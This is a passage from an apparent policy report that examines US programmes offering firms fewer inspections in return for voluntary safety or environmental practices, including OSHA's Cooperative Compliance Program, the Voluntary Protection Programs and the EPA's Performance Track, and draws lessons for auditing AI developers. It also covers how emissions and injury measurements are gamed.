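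The study infers crowding out from changes in pollution and has no direct evidence of what managers felt. Where enforcement was weak, a similar pattern would appear if regulators stepped up enforcement because they expected problems, so selection may still bias the result. The average plant also discharged only about a third of what its permit allowed, so some of the added pollution may have come from plants that stayed within their legal limits. At the paper mills, where fines were rare, each fine seems to have strongly deterred violations across the state. Even taken at face value, the evidence is a reason to avoid weak threats and does not undermine the case for strong ones.

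A regulator may also be able to watch firms closely without threatening them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed American facilities that were regulated under the Clean Air Act and had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

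According to this finding, surveillance helped but the threat did harm. That is a problem for inspection relief, because a regulator that rewards a promise by withdrawing its inspectors removes one of the conditions under which firms kept such promises. A safer reward for a developer that volunteers a new practice would be relief that starts only after several audits have found the practice in use, and that keeps some surprise visits.

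## Workplace programmes that offered fewer inspections for safety practices

In 1997, OSHA offered about 12,000 dangerous workplaces a much lower chance of inspection as soon as they agreed to adopt a safety programme. Most accepted, but a court stopped the scheme. Since 1982, OSHA has also exempted a smaller group of workplaces from routine inspections, but only after reviewing their safety practices on site. According to Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999), the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Fish and Wildlife Service had also tried to replace inspections with cooperative programmes.

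### The pilot in Maine

In 1990, Maine's rate of workplace injury and illness was 63 percent above the national rate. OSHA responded with a pilot for the 200 employers with the most workers' compensation claims, which employed 30 percent of the state's workforce. The Portland Press Herald (1993) reported that these employers could choose to inspect their own workplaces and plan their own fixes for safety problems. By 1997, OSHA was running similar programmes in nine states.

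Some accounts credit the Maine pilot with a 70 percent fall in serious injuries. OSHA (1997) cites the success of the early programmes in its directive taking the idea nationwide, as a reason for expanding them, but gives no injury figures and no comparison with similar employers outside them. Without that comparison, even a 70 percent fall would not show how much the pilot reduced injuries. Injury rates were falling across the United States in the 1990s, partly because rising compensation costs had led states to reform their compensation systems and employers to start their own safety programmes. Firms with unusually many claims in one year also tend to have fewer the next, whatever the regulator does. This tendency probably had only a modest effect in Maine, because the employers with the most claims are mostly large ones, whose totals depend less on luck.

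OSHA also found that compensation data differed from state to state, and that ranking employers by their number of claims was unfair to those with many workers. For the national programme, it therefore used injury rates from its own survey of about 80,000 workplaces.

### The offer of 1997

The Cooperative Compliance Program was open to workplaces with a rate of at least 7.0 on the following measure, which counts cases that led to lost workdays or restricted work:

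rate = (injuries and illnesses × 200,000) / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a factory with 200 full-time workers reached the threshold at 14 cases. OSHA excluded the most dangerous workplaces, which it planned to inspect within the year. These workplaces had rates of at least 28, or rates of at least 20 and a bad record, such as wilful violations or violations that had contributed to a death.

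OSHA sent every eligible employer a letter saying it had been selected for inspection but could join the programme instead. Employers that declined would get a comprehensive inspection by the end of 1999. OSHA would move those that joined to a secondary list and inspect no more than 30 percent of the workplaces on that list over two years, choosing them at random. Workplaces with up to 100 workers, in firms of up to 500, could reduce their chance of inspection to 10 percent by also working with safety consultants whom OSHA funded through the states.

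In return, the employer signed an agreement to find and correct hazards, involve its workers, send OSHA its injury log each year and set up a comprehensive safety and health programme. OSHA set no target for reducing injuries, so an employer could not lose its inspection relief simply by keeping more honest records. OSHA expected recorded injuries to rise at some workplaces at first, as workers became more aware of hazards and reported more.

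Relief applied only to scheduled inspections, so inspectors would still come after a death, a catastrophe or a complaint. If OSHA learned that an employer was breaking the agreement, it could return the employer to the primary list, where inspection was certain.

The main weakness of the design was that relief began when the employer signed, before anyone had checked for a safety programme. Suppose that an inspection costs an employer $50,000 in fines, repairs and lost time if it has no safety programme, but only $20,000 if it has a good one, and that the programme costs $25,000 over the two years. Leaving aside what the employer would save by having fewer injuries, its choices are:

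| Choice | Cost of the programme | Expected cost of inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the offer | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Join and keep the promise | $25,000 | $6,000 | $31,000 |
| Join and do nothing | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

In this example, an employer spends least by joining the programme and doing nothing. Keeping the promise would be worthwhile only if OSHA caught nearly half of the employers that did nothing and that it had not drawn for inspection, and sent them back to the primary list. OSHA would have had to rely mostly on workers' complaints to catch them.

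### Why most employers accepted

More than 10,000 employers, or 87 percent of those invited, joined the programme, according to Relias Media's *DOL defends partnership program in court*. This is strong evidence that employers will join in return for fewer inspections, but much weaker evidence that the offer spread good practices, since signing was free and employers could withdraw at any time.

The response differed sharply from that to the EPA's Audit Policy, which mostly covered facilities that were seldom inspected. OSHA had just written to the employers on its list to say that it would inspect them. In the example above, an ordinary employer with a 1 percent chance of inspection each year has an expected inspection cost of about $1,000 over two years. A 70 percent cut would save it $700, far less than the cost of a $25,000 safety programme. The same cut would save $35,000 for an employer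 that is certain to be inspected.

The high acceptance rate also made it feasible for OSHA to carry out its threat. If all 12,000 employers had declined, OSHA would have had to inspect every one of them in about two years. With 87 percent joining, it had to inspect only the roughly 1,600 that declined and at most about 3,100 of those that joined. A regulator can threaten far more inspections than it could carry out, as long as most firms give in.

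OSHA planned to evaluate the programme every year for five years by comparing injuries and violations at participating and non-participating workplaces. Even if the programme had survived, the comparison would have been hard to interpret. The few employers that declined were probably unusual, and OSHA would have inspected all of them. Participants would have promised to adopt safety practices and faced occasional inspections, so the comparison would have lacked a group with neither the promise nor inspections.

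### Why the court treated the offer as a rule

In February 1998, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued, and the court suspended the programme while it considered the case. Some business leaders called the programme too punitive and vindictive, according to *DOL defends partnership program in court* (1999). The Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, defended it as an effective way to target the country's most dangerous workplaces and argued that employers were free to stay out.

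US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. In April 1999, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. U.S. Dept. of Labor* (1999) that OSHA should have done this for its programme. Employers could decline to join without breaking the law, but the court did not accept that this made the programme voluntary, and called its voluntary form "a veil for the threat it obscures". The Chamber argued that an inspection could be as burdensome as a fine, and OSHA did not deny it. OSHA had also written that it wanted to "leverage" its limited resources, which the court took to mean that it was using its power to inspect to make employers do what it wanted.

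OSHA conceded that its directive was a rule of some kind, but claimed two exceptions to the requirement for public comment. The full judgment on FindLaw explains why both failed:

- **Procedural rules.** An agency can change its own procedures without asking the public. The court suggested that OSHA might have qualified if it had only let employers replace an official inspection with an equivalent one of their own. But the programme required more than existing law did. Employers had to address hazards such as poor ergonomics whether or not a regulation covered them, and generally follow voluntary standards, industry practices and even suppliers' safety recommendations.
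- **Statements of policy.** An agency can also announce how it intends to use its discretion. OSHA had left itself hardly any, because it had already decided to inspect every employer that declined, and it admitted that inspectors in the field would have no choice in the matter.

OSHA also argued that, because rules with legal force are substantive, a rule without legal force must be procedural. The court rejected this reasoning, comparing it to the claim that women must be immortal because all men are mortal. One of the three judges dissented, only because he thought a lower court should have heard the case first. He agreed that OSHA should have consulted the public.

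Whether the offer was a reward or a threat depends on what OSHA would have done without it. If OSHA would have inspected all 12,000 workplaces anyway, the programme let employers avoid most inspections and left nobody worse off. But OSHA did not claim that it would have. Suppose each employer would otherwise have had a 20 percent chance of inspection over the two years. The programme then raised that chance to 100 percent for employers that declined and possibly to 30 percent for those that joined, so even employers that joined could be more likely to be inspected than if there had been no programme.

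Employers value relief from inspections only if inspections are burdensome, but that burden can also make the offer legally binding. The court relied on it to conclude that OSHA was imposing a rule. A vague promise that left inspectors more discretion would have been easier to defend in court, but fewer employers would have changed their practices for it. A US regulator that offered AI developers a large cut in audits for practices the law did not require would probably face the same challenge, unless Congress had authorised the scheme or the regulator had first asked for public comment. Relief for developers that proved they were complying with existing duties would be easier to defend.

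The court left OSHA free to reissue the directive after public consultation. It did not decide the Chamber's separate claim that the inspections would violate constitutional limits on searches. The Federalist Society's *D.C. Circuit Vacates OSHA Directive* welcomed the decision as a check on agencies that try to avoid public comment.

OSHA kept its list of dangerous workplaces but stopped offering fewer inspections in exchange for safety practices. Relias Media's *OSHA program finally dies in federal court* reports that Labor Secretary Alexis Herman stressed that the ruling did not affect the targeting of inspections. The Site-Specific Targeting programme started the same year, and its lotteries later showed that inspections reduce injuries.

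In 1999, Congress considered a bill that offered a different kind of relief, exempting an employer from fines for a year if a private consultant certified that it complied with the law. A U.S. Senate committee report emphasised that OSHA could still inspect any of these workplaces and remove employers from the programme if they did not act in good faith. The regulator could therefore still find violations, but employers would pay less for committing them. This is a serious drawback, given the evidence that visible fines also deter other firms.

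### The Voluntary Protection Programs

Under the older scheme, OSHA checks employers before it rewards them. According to GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, a workplace can join only if its safety system has been running for at least a year. Managers and workers must both take part in the system, which must identify and control hazards and train employees to avoid them. The workplace's injury rates must be below its industry's average, and OSHA must not have cited it for a wilful violation in the previous three years.

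Three to five OSHA staff then spend about four days at the site interviewing workers, looking around and checking the injury figures. Volunteers from other participating workplaces do some of this work. A workplace that passes is exempt from programmed inspections, the routine visits that OSHA schedules in advance, but inspectors still respond to deaths, serious injuries and complaints. Most participants belong to the top level, called Star, and OSHA reviews them every three to five years. Between reviews, they assess themselves and report their injury rates annually.

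SHARP, a related scheme, also checks employers before rewarding them. Paquette and Sighinolfi, two Maine officials who promote it, explain in *A safer workplace is in everyone's best interest* that employers must pass a comprehensive audit before OSHA takes them off its scheduled inspection list for two years.

Checking workplaces before admitting them to a programme makes symbolic adoption harder, but it takes a lot of staff time. An initial review of a Voluntary Protection Programs site takes 12 to 20 staff-days. OSHA and its state partners inspect under 1 percent of workplaces a year, so exempting a typical workplace for five years saves them less than a twentieth of an inspection. The saving may be larger at big or hazardous plants, which inspectors probably visit more often. Even so, GAO concluded that expanding the programme left OSHA with fewer resources for checking other workplaces.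 A regulator that wants to free up inspectors by inspecting some firms less should choose firms it would otherwise visit often.

The programme has also spread slowly. It doubled in size between 2003 and 2008, but after 26 years it covered only 2,174 of about 8.6 million worksites, or one in 4,000. The participating worksites tended to be large and employed 885,000 workers in total. Employers said its benefits included lower insurance premiums and higher productivity, and inspection relief was probably worth little to most of them.

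To expand the programme, OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new sites. The regions missed the target every year from 2003 to 2008. In 2004, they approved 158 sites against a target of 255. In 2008, OSHA made the injury-rate requirement easier to meet. Staff with recruitment targets have a reason to admit doubtful applicants and to keep members they should remove. GAO found members that should have left, but it did not show that the targets caused lax decisions.

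### Participants with deaths, violations and high injury rates

Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 participating sites. OSHA's rules required its regional offices to review each site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme. GAO found no record of any such review in the programme's files, so it reconstructed what had happened from inspection files and interviews. One site had three fatal accidents. Another received seven citations for serious violations related to a death and one for discrepancies in its injury log, but kept its Star status.

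GAO's finding concerns oversight, since OSHA could not show that it had reconsidered the exemptions of sites where workers died. The deaths do not show that participating sites were more dangerous than other workplaces. About six workers a year died among several hundred thousand, well below the national rate for 2007, when more than 5,800 Americans died from injuries at work. However, the national rate covers riskier jobs and many deaths that OSHA would not investigate, and the list of sites with deaths may have been incomplete.

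Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found similar problems. It concluded that 236 of the 1,834 participants in fiscal year 2012, or 13 percent, did not fully protect their workers. Of these, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average for two or three years. Inspectors had cited the other 79 for serious, wilful or repeat violations after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals. Most of the 236 stayed in the programme.

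| What happened to the sites | 30 sites with deaths, 2003–2008 | 79 sites with citations, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with no change in status | 17 | 55 |
| Stayed on conditional status | 5 | 2 |
| Left or were about to leave | 5 | 22 |
| OSHA's inspection still open | 3 | 0 |

OSHA's policy allowed participants with high injury rates to stay in the programme for up to six years. OSHA took three or four years to establish that a site's average rate was too high, then gave the site two more years to reduce it. Of the 108 sites whose injury rates had exceeded their industry's average for three years, OSHA put 75 on a two-year plan and five withdrew. For the remaining 28, OSHA had either not acted or not recorded what it did.

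OSHA also administered the programme poorly. It kept records in at least 11 databases that did not agree, and could not say exactly how many participants it had. Its national records showed overdue reviews for 200 sites. After OSHA supplied corrections, reviews of 127 sites, or 7 percent, were still at least six months late. Late reviews matter because participants get no routine inspections in the meantime.

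These records suggest that the programme offers little enforcement leverage. Only 22 of the 79 sites with citations left or were about to leave, and a typical workplace that leaves faces far less scrutiny than Harrington's strict group, because OSHA seldom inspects ordinary workplaces. A workplace that leaves also loses the flag and plaque that OSHA gives to new members, which its managers and customers may value more than the exemption.

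### OSHA's defence

OSHA agreed with the recommendations in both reviews. But it told the inspector general that the 13 percent figure was misleading, because a workplace with an above-average injury rate may still protect its workers properly. Injury rates fluctuate, especially at small sites, and OSHA considers many other signs of a good safety system. It also pointed out that only 6 percent of participants had exceeded the average over three years.

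The argument about fluctuation is partly right. In an industry that averages 3 injuries a year for every 100 workers, a site with 145 workers, the median size in 2008, would average about 4.4 injuries a year. A site of that size that was twice as safe would average about 2.2. If injuries happen independently, the safer site still has about a 7 percent chance of recording a higher injury rate than its industry's average in any one year, but less than a 1 percent chance over three years combined.

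OSHA therefore had good reason to average several years of data before judging a site. But once a site of this size has exceeded its industry's average over three years, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and two more years of exemption are harder to defend. OSHA could have ended the exemption then and still given the site time to improve. Smaller sites deserve more caution, and almost two-fifths of participants had fewer than 100 workers.

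OSHA answered the point about citations by saying it had already changed its rules. Since May 2013, it has had to mark a site as inactive within ten days if a death or catastrophe there leads to an inspection. Previously, the regional office decided what to do. The inspector general also wanted OSHA to work out why its reviews had missed the problems at these sites. A serious accident at an exempt workplace may mean that managers became careless after the review, or that the review was never good enough to detect the danger. In the second case, other exempt workplaces may also have undetected dangers. An AI regulator would have the same reason to re-examine its audit methods after a serious incident at a developer that had earned fewer inspections.

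### Whether the programme reduces injuries

OSHA often cited a statistic that the average participant's injury rate was 52 percent below its industry's average. Even if accurate, this would be weak evidence of the programme's effect, because workplaces need low injury rates to join. The statistic was also unreliable, because for 38 of 63 sites that the inspector general checked, the injury rates used in it differed by at least half from those in OSHA's own on-site reviews. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury-rate requirement to press workers not to report injuries.

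In 2005, the polling company Gallup completed a study for OSHA that was meant to measure the programme's effect. It sent questionnaires to all 834 workplaces in the federal part of the programme, but only 34 percent completed them, and nobody verified their answers. Gallup did not account for other causes of changes in injury rates, and devoted two-thirds of its report to participants' outreach and mentoring. GAO judged the results unusable as evidence of the programme's effectiveness. As of 2009, OSHA had never compared participants with similar workplaces outside the programme and had no plans to, because it considered participants' low injury rates sufficient proof. The research on OHSAS 18001 certificates is better evidence that checked safety systems can reduce injuries, but those certificates did not exempt workplaces from inspections.

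Delays in admitting workplaces could have provided a fairer comparison. In 2012, applications waited about three months on average before OSHA accepted them for processing, but 687 days in one region with a backlog. If the backlog was unrelated to how safe the applicants were, researchers could have compared injuries at workplaces still waiting with injuries at similar ones that other regions had already admitted. Both groups would have chosen to apply and already had safety systems in place, so the comparison would mainly have measured the effect of membership, including the exemption. But it would have required accurate injury figures and a reliable list of applicants. OSHA's national and regional databases each listed about 150 applicants that year, and only 19 appeared in both.

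## The EPA's Performance Track programme

In 2000, the EPA set up the National Environmental Performance Track, a programme similar to OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs. OSHA staff visit a workplace before they exempt it from routine inspections, but the EPA's programme did not include such a visit. Coglianese and Nash (2014) report in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that 783 facilities, ranging from chemical plants to post offices, joined before the EPA closed the programme in 2009.

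The EPA pictured facilities along a bell curve. A few were environmental leaders, most did little more than obey the law, and some failed to meet even basic standards. The agency planned to reward the leaders and use the inspectors' time this saved on the worst facilities. It expected managers in the middle to see the rewards and improve their facilities to qualify, shifting the whole curve toward better performance.

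### Four conditions and a written application

To join, a facility had to:

- run an environmental management system, similar to those certified under ISO 14001
- have a record of compliance, with no criminal environmental conviction in the past five years and no more than two significant violations in the past three
- show two past environmental improvements and commit itself to four more that went beyond the law (one and two for facilities with fewer than 50 employees)
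- inform its neighbours about its effects on the environment and respond to their concerns

Members chose their own goals, mostly from a list, and had three years to reach them. The EPA asked for "significant" goals but did not define how ambitious they had to be. Members reported their progress each year and had to reapply every three years.

The EPA checked applicants' compliance records but otherwise relied on a form of about 29 pages. It visited some members after admitting them, making about 250 visits over the life of the programme. In 2003, it visited 24 facilities and found substandard management systems at 15, although their applications had passed. Facilities could audit their own systems until 2004, when the EPA began to require an independent assessment. Coglianese and Nash report that the problems then declined. The agency came to concentrate its visits on members without such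 an assessment, so 15 out of 24 may overstate how common weak systems were. Even so, by visiting, the EPA found facilities that had adopted their systems only symbolically, which it had not detected from the form.

### Why the inspection reward was weak

Members became a low priority for routine federal inspections. They could also report some air emissions less often and store hazardous waste for longer. The EPA publicised their names, let them fly a Performance Track flag and invited their managers to meet senior officials.

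Fewer federal inspections were worth little because the states did most of the inspecting. The EPA could encourage states to follow its example but did not require them to. By September 2006, according to Coglianese and Nash, fifteen states had agreed to treat members as a low priority, three of them only if the facility had also joined the state's own programme. *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), a review by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, cites a count of 11 out of 57 states and territories, though the EPA said that the chart behind it was incomplete. The EPA also gave states a reason to refuse by judging their environmental agencies partly on how many inspections they carried out. A state that inspected members less often risked a worse evaluation.

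The EPA's Office of Inspector General found that federal inspections fell at member facilities while state inspections mostly continued. For example, a plant that expected two federal and eight state inspections over ten years would still get eight if the EPA stopped its routine visits and the state changed nothing. One EPA assessment found that members received slightly more inspections than non-members, perhaps because members tended to be larger. A national AI regulator that promised developers fewer audits would have the same difficulty delivering that reduction if individual states audited them too.

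The other concessions were also small. In 2004, the EPA estimated that lighter monitoring and more flexible rules would save all members together about $700,000 over three years, or no more than a few thousand dollars each. In a 2006 survey, regulatory benefits ranked last among twelve possible reasons for joining. This suggests that the promise of fewer inspections did little to attract members, so the programme is a poor test of whether a serious promise would spread good practices. The survey doesn't show that companies are indifferent to inspections, because most of these facilities had never had the chance of a large reduction.

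### What members achieved

In 2006, the EPA Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 40 of 357 members, leaving out recreation sites because few environmental rules applied to them. It checked whether the sampled members had reached their goals and compared their compliance and toxic releases with their industries' averages.

| Test | Facilities with data | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
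| Met every goal in a three-year cycle | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| No worse than the industry average on any compliance measure | 35 | 22 | 13 |
| Toxic releases below the industry average | 27 | 22 | 5 |

The EPA objected that the first test misunderstood the programme. The agency had encouraged members to set "stretch" goals that they might miss, and the 30 facilities had met half of their 118 goals. The EPA thought the size of the improvements mattered more. On average, the 40 facilities had improved by 16 percent on the measures they had chosen, although conditions had worsened at five of them.

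This defence is fair for any single goal, since a plant that aims to cut its waste by 30 percent and manages 20 has done more than one that aims for 2 percent and succeeds. But the EPA would not remove a member for missing its goals as long as it made some progress, so facilities could promise a lot at little risk, and outsiders could not tell an ambitious commitment from an empty one. Members also reported only on the goals they had picked, so a plant could save water while its air pollution rose and still look successful.

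The EPA also let members adjust their figures for changes in production. If a factory's output grows by 50 percent and its pollution by 20 percent, its pollution per unit falls by 20 percent. The adjusted figure is useful for judging how efficiently the factory runs, but the people living nearby still breathe more pollution. The inspector general's office used unadjusted figures except where a facility had set its goal in adjusted terms.

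Even real improvements may have had little to do with the programme. Coglianese and Nash point out that members often chose to cut water use, energy use or waste, which saves money. Non-members had the same financial reason to make such cuts, but nobody collected comparable figures from them.

### Compliance after joining

The EPA took the inspector general's results on compliance and toxic releases as proof that members led their peers. Most of the sampled members did better than average, but an average is easy to beat when a few plants cause most of the pollution. If nine plants each release 1,000 pounds of toxic chemicals and a tenth releases 91,000, the average is 10,000 pounds and nine out of ten plants are below it. The compliance test, by contrast, was hard to pass, because a facility failed if it did worse than average on just one of several measures. The sample was also small. The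 EPA Office of Inspector General gives a margin of error of 15 percentage points, so the share of members that failed the compliance test could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

Five of the 40 facilities, two of them chemical plants, are missing from the compliance comparison because no one had inspected them in the previous five years. The EPA had admitted them knowing little about whether they obeyed the law. It nevertheless argued in its 2003 strategic plan for the programme that self-auditing, together with independent audits, "makes traditional inspections largely unnecessary for program members".

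The programme also created hardly any enforcement leverage. In November 2006, the EPA's compliance database listed about 500 member facilities, 20 of which had current significant violations. The EPA replied that these facilities had all met its criteria when they applied, and that the criteria allowed up to two such violations in three years. As of August 2006, it had not asked any member to leave because of a violation, although it had removed members for weak management systems or missing reports. A member that broke the law therefore had little reason to fear removal, and would have lost little if it had been removed.

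Neither the inspector general nor Coglianese and Nash estimated whether facilities committed more violations once the EPA inspected them less. Any effect would have been hard to detect because state inspectors still visited most members.

### Whether members were top performers

The EPA described members as the country's "top" environmental performers. Coglianese and Nash, whose research the EPA partly funded, found no evidence for this. The agency admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants (75 percent) and often coached them through several rounds of corrections until their applications met the standard. It collected data on environmental achievements only from applicants, so it could not know whether similar facilities that had not applied were doing better.

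Coglianese and Nash found that facilities the EPA admitted released fewer pounds of toxic chemicals than those it turned away, but they found no significant difference on other measures, including releases weighted by their danger to people. Of 129 members they examined, 83 ranked in the riskier half of all facilities that reported toxic releases, based on the estimated risk to people nearby. The ranking does not adjust for a facility's size, so a large, well-run plant in a city can rank badly. Coglianese and Nash do not claim that members were less responsible than other firms.

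Coglianese and Nash paired five members with five similar facilities that had never applied, and separately surveyed 3,947 facilities in four industries. The members, whom they call "extroverts", differed mainly in how much they valued government recognition and how readily they sought contact with people outside the company. Five pairs are too few to support firm conclusions on their own, but the survey results were consistent with the comparison. A regulator that rewards firms for volunteering may therefore select the ones that like dealing with regulators. Among AI developers, those would be the companies with large policy teams, which don't necessarily have the best safety practices.

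### Why the programme ended

Environmental groups had attacked Performance Track since 2005 for relaxing the rules on polluters. In December 2008, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* quoted Lisa Jackson, who was about to become head of the EPA, as calling it "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She announced its end in March 2009. Her official reasons were that the EPA had developed the programme "in a different era" and that members of Congress and others had asked her to stop it. Coglianese and Nash think that money and staff probably mattered too. The programme employed about 28 people in 2006, and some EPA officials doubted that it was worth writing special rules for so few plants.

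In *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, a 2010 study from the research organisation RAND, Hassell, Clancy and colleagues were more hopeful about the general approach. They judged that the programme's concept, design and implementation had each been a mixed success, but recommended that the EPA keep experimenting with voluntary programmes, with a tighter focus, independent evaluation and new ways to verify environmental performance.

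According to Coglianese and Nash, the RAND researchers also regretted that the EPA had dropped its plan for a second, more demanding level of membership. With only one level, a facility that barely qualified received the same rewards as an outstanding one and could earn no further relief. The EPA had struggled to decide what the higher level should require, and some officials worried that it would imply that existing members were not top performers.

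### Strict entry or wide membership

Coglianese and Nash argue that better management could not have turned Performance Track into a substitute for ordinary regulation, because any such programme has to choose between strict entry requirements and wide membership.

They start from the fact that a company joins a voluntary programme only if the rewards are worth more to it than the cost of joining and staying in. Suppose that membership is worth $5,000 to a typical plant. If entry requires only a $3,000 application, the plant will join, but so will many mediocre ones, and membership will be weak evidence that a plant protects the environment well. If entry requires an inspection and improvements that cost $30,000, membership will be stronger evidence, but only plants that value it unusually highly will apply.

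A regulator could try to escape this choice by offering a much larger reward, say one worth $40,000. The typical plant would then accept even the strict terms. But a large reward also attracts plants that don't deserve it, and critics will object if those plants receive it. The regulator then demands more evidence and more improvements, which raises the cost of entry and drives firms away again. Coglianese and Nash conclude that agencies that offer larger rewards also demand more from firms, so generous programmes stay small too. This is a claim about how agencies behave, and it would be weaker if a regulator found a cheap way to check firms that was hard to fool.

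In the 1990s, the EPA's New England office ran a programme called StarTrack, through which it offered participants a possible exemption from routine inspections and forgave most violations that they disclosed and corrected within 60 days. In return, participants had to audit themselves every year, publish a report on their environmental performance and have an outside body certify their audits every third year. The office invited 1,300 facilities, but only 15 were taking part by 1999. Some complained about the cost and said that the EPA had not delivered the benefits.

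The EPA designed Performance Track to be easier to join, and it grew larger, but not by enough to change an industry. The EPA Office of Inspector General cites an estimate that about 5,000 American facilities met at least some of the basic entry criteria. In January 2007, the programme had 417 active members, about 8 percent of that number. The EPA had loosened its checks enough to undermine the label, yet most of the facilities that might have qualified did not join.

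### The workplace programmes as a test

OSHA's experience supports the first half of the argument. Its Voluntary Protection Programs involve a demanding on-site review, and Coglianese and Nash report that they had only 542 members in 2000, after 18 years. Yet the four OSHA regions with good records approved between 83 and 99 percent of applicants, a higher share than Performance Track did. Coglianese and Nash infer that OSHA's programme is also easy to get into, but weak candidates may not apply when they know that OSHA will check their site. A high admission rate is therefore poor evidence of lax admission standards, and much weaker evidence than the deficient management systems that the EPA found on its visits.

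Most employers accepted OSHA's 1997 offer to dangerous workplaces, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that a regulator can rarely offer enough. OSHA created a large reward by making the alternative worse. The EPA could not do the same because the states controlled most inspections. But OSHA attracted this many members with a very loose entry requirement, as employers only had to sign an agreement.

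There would have been too few inspectors to combine that offer with a strict review. If each review took 12 to 20 staff-days, as in the Voluntary Protection Programs, reviewing 10,000 workplaces would take 120,000 to 200,000 staff-days. At 220 working days a year, that would occupy about 550 to 900 inspectors for a full year, or roughly a third to a half of all inspectors at OSHA and its state partners. A regulator can delegate this work to third-party auditors, as the EPA did with management systems from 2004, but the experiment in Gujarat showed how unreliable auditors can be when the firms they check choose and pay them.

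There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator would face much less of a trade-off between strict entry requirements and wide membership. It could review five to ten companies individually, and even a strict programme might cover most of the industry if the reward were large enough.

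## Measuring emissions and verifying AI safety

A strict review of five to ten AI developers is useful only if the reviewers can tell which of them are safe. Regulators can often measure a factory's emissions with instruments, although firms and even local governments have found ways to distort the readings. No instrument measures an AI developer's safety, so regulators must judge it from tests, documents and interviews.

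### What makes an emission measurable

PM2.5 is defined as airborne particles less than 2.5 micrometres across. It is measured in micrograms per cubic metre of air, using a filter that traps the particles for laboratory analysis. According to Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, the American rules in force between 2001 and 2013 required an area's daily readings to average less than 15 micrograms per cubic metre over three years, with a separate limit of 35 for its worst days.

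Someone had to judge that 15 was low enough, because that could not be determined by measuring with a filter. But once the limit is law, a county cannot choose its own, and two technicians with the same equipment should get nearly the same reading.

### Good behaviour on test days

Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for years. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The first of them were 2009 models, but the EPA did not issue a notice of violation until September 2015. Its laboratory readings had been correct, but they did not show how much the cars emitted on the road.

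Whole counties seem to have done something similar without special software. To save money, the EPA let many sites measure particulate pollution every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per monitor, instead of every day, which costs $41,000. It published the sampling dates in advance. Zou used satellite images to estimate pollution on the days in between. Particulate pollution near these sites was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to over 7 percent when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been clean. Sites that sampled every day showed no gap.

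Zou could not observe who cut back. On monitored days, cities were 10 percent more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, so local governments may have coordinated some of the reductions. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more common in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and could presumably slow down for a day.

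A gap of this size can hide a violation. Suppose a county's air averages 15.8 micrograms on unmonitored days and 14.7, or 7 percent less, on monitored days. Its true average is 15.6, over the limit of 15, but its official average is 14.7.

Some authorities may also switch monitors off when they expect bad readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. Researchers can detect this kind of gaming because a pollutant leaves physical traces that someone else can measure, as Zou did with satellites.

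### Injuries that employers count themselves

Regulators have no instrument that counts workplace injuries, so they rely on employers to decide which injuries meet the legal definition, log them and report them. Michigan is a good place to test this system, because employers there must report every work-related amputation to the state's safety agency within 24 hours, and hospitals separately report the ones they treat. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2024), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, matched the two sets of reports for 2016 to 2018. They found 1,366 amputations, of which employers had reported 575, or 42 percent. Employers with at least 250 workers reported 68 percent of theirs, and those with ten or fewer reported 18 percent.

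The true share is probably lower, because some amputations are on neither list. Hospitals reported 362 (63 percent) of the 575 cases that employers reported. If hospitals also reported 63 percent of the cases that employers did not, then their 1,153 reports are 63 percent of a total of about 1,830, of which employers reported only 31 percent. Reilly and colleagues got the same total from a more elaborate statistical model.

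The missing reports left workers in danger. Inspectors visited 327 of the workplaces where someone had lost a finger or limb, and at 179 of them the employer had not yet fixed the hazard.

Many employers also fail to send OSHA their yearly injury totals, which the agency uses to choose workplaces for inspection. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimates that employers submitted 2018 totals for only 46 percent of the about 459,000 workplaces required to report. In 2019, OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have reported and mailed reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. It later sent three times as many postcards and increased its citations for failing to report from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022. More workplaces now submit their totals.

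The injury totals that employers do submit may be fairly accurate. Johnson and colleagues cite a comparison with workers' compensation claims that found no systematic under-reporting to OSHA's earlier survey, and OSHA audits that found little misreporting. Research on a similar national survey suggests that employers record obvious injuries such as amputations well, but often miss conditions that are harder to diagnose, such as hearing loss. An employer may therefore record an amputation in its log but not call OSHA within a day.

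An AI developer that wanted lighter audits would also have a reason to leave incidents out of its reports, and inspectors could not check those reports against hospital records, as they can with injuries.

| | Fine particles | Workplace injuries | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Particles below a set size | Injuries that meet a legal definition | No settled definition |
| Unit | Micrograms per cubic metre | Cases per 100 full-time workers | None |
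| Instrument | Filter or laser monitor | The employer's log | Tests, documents and interviews |
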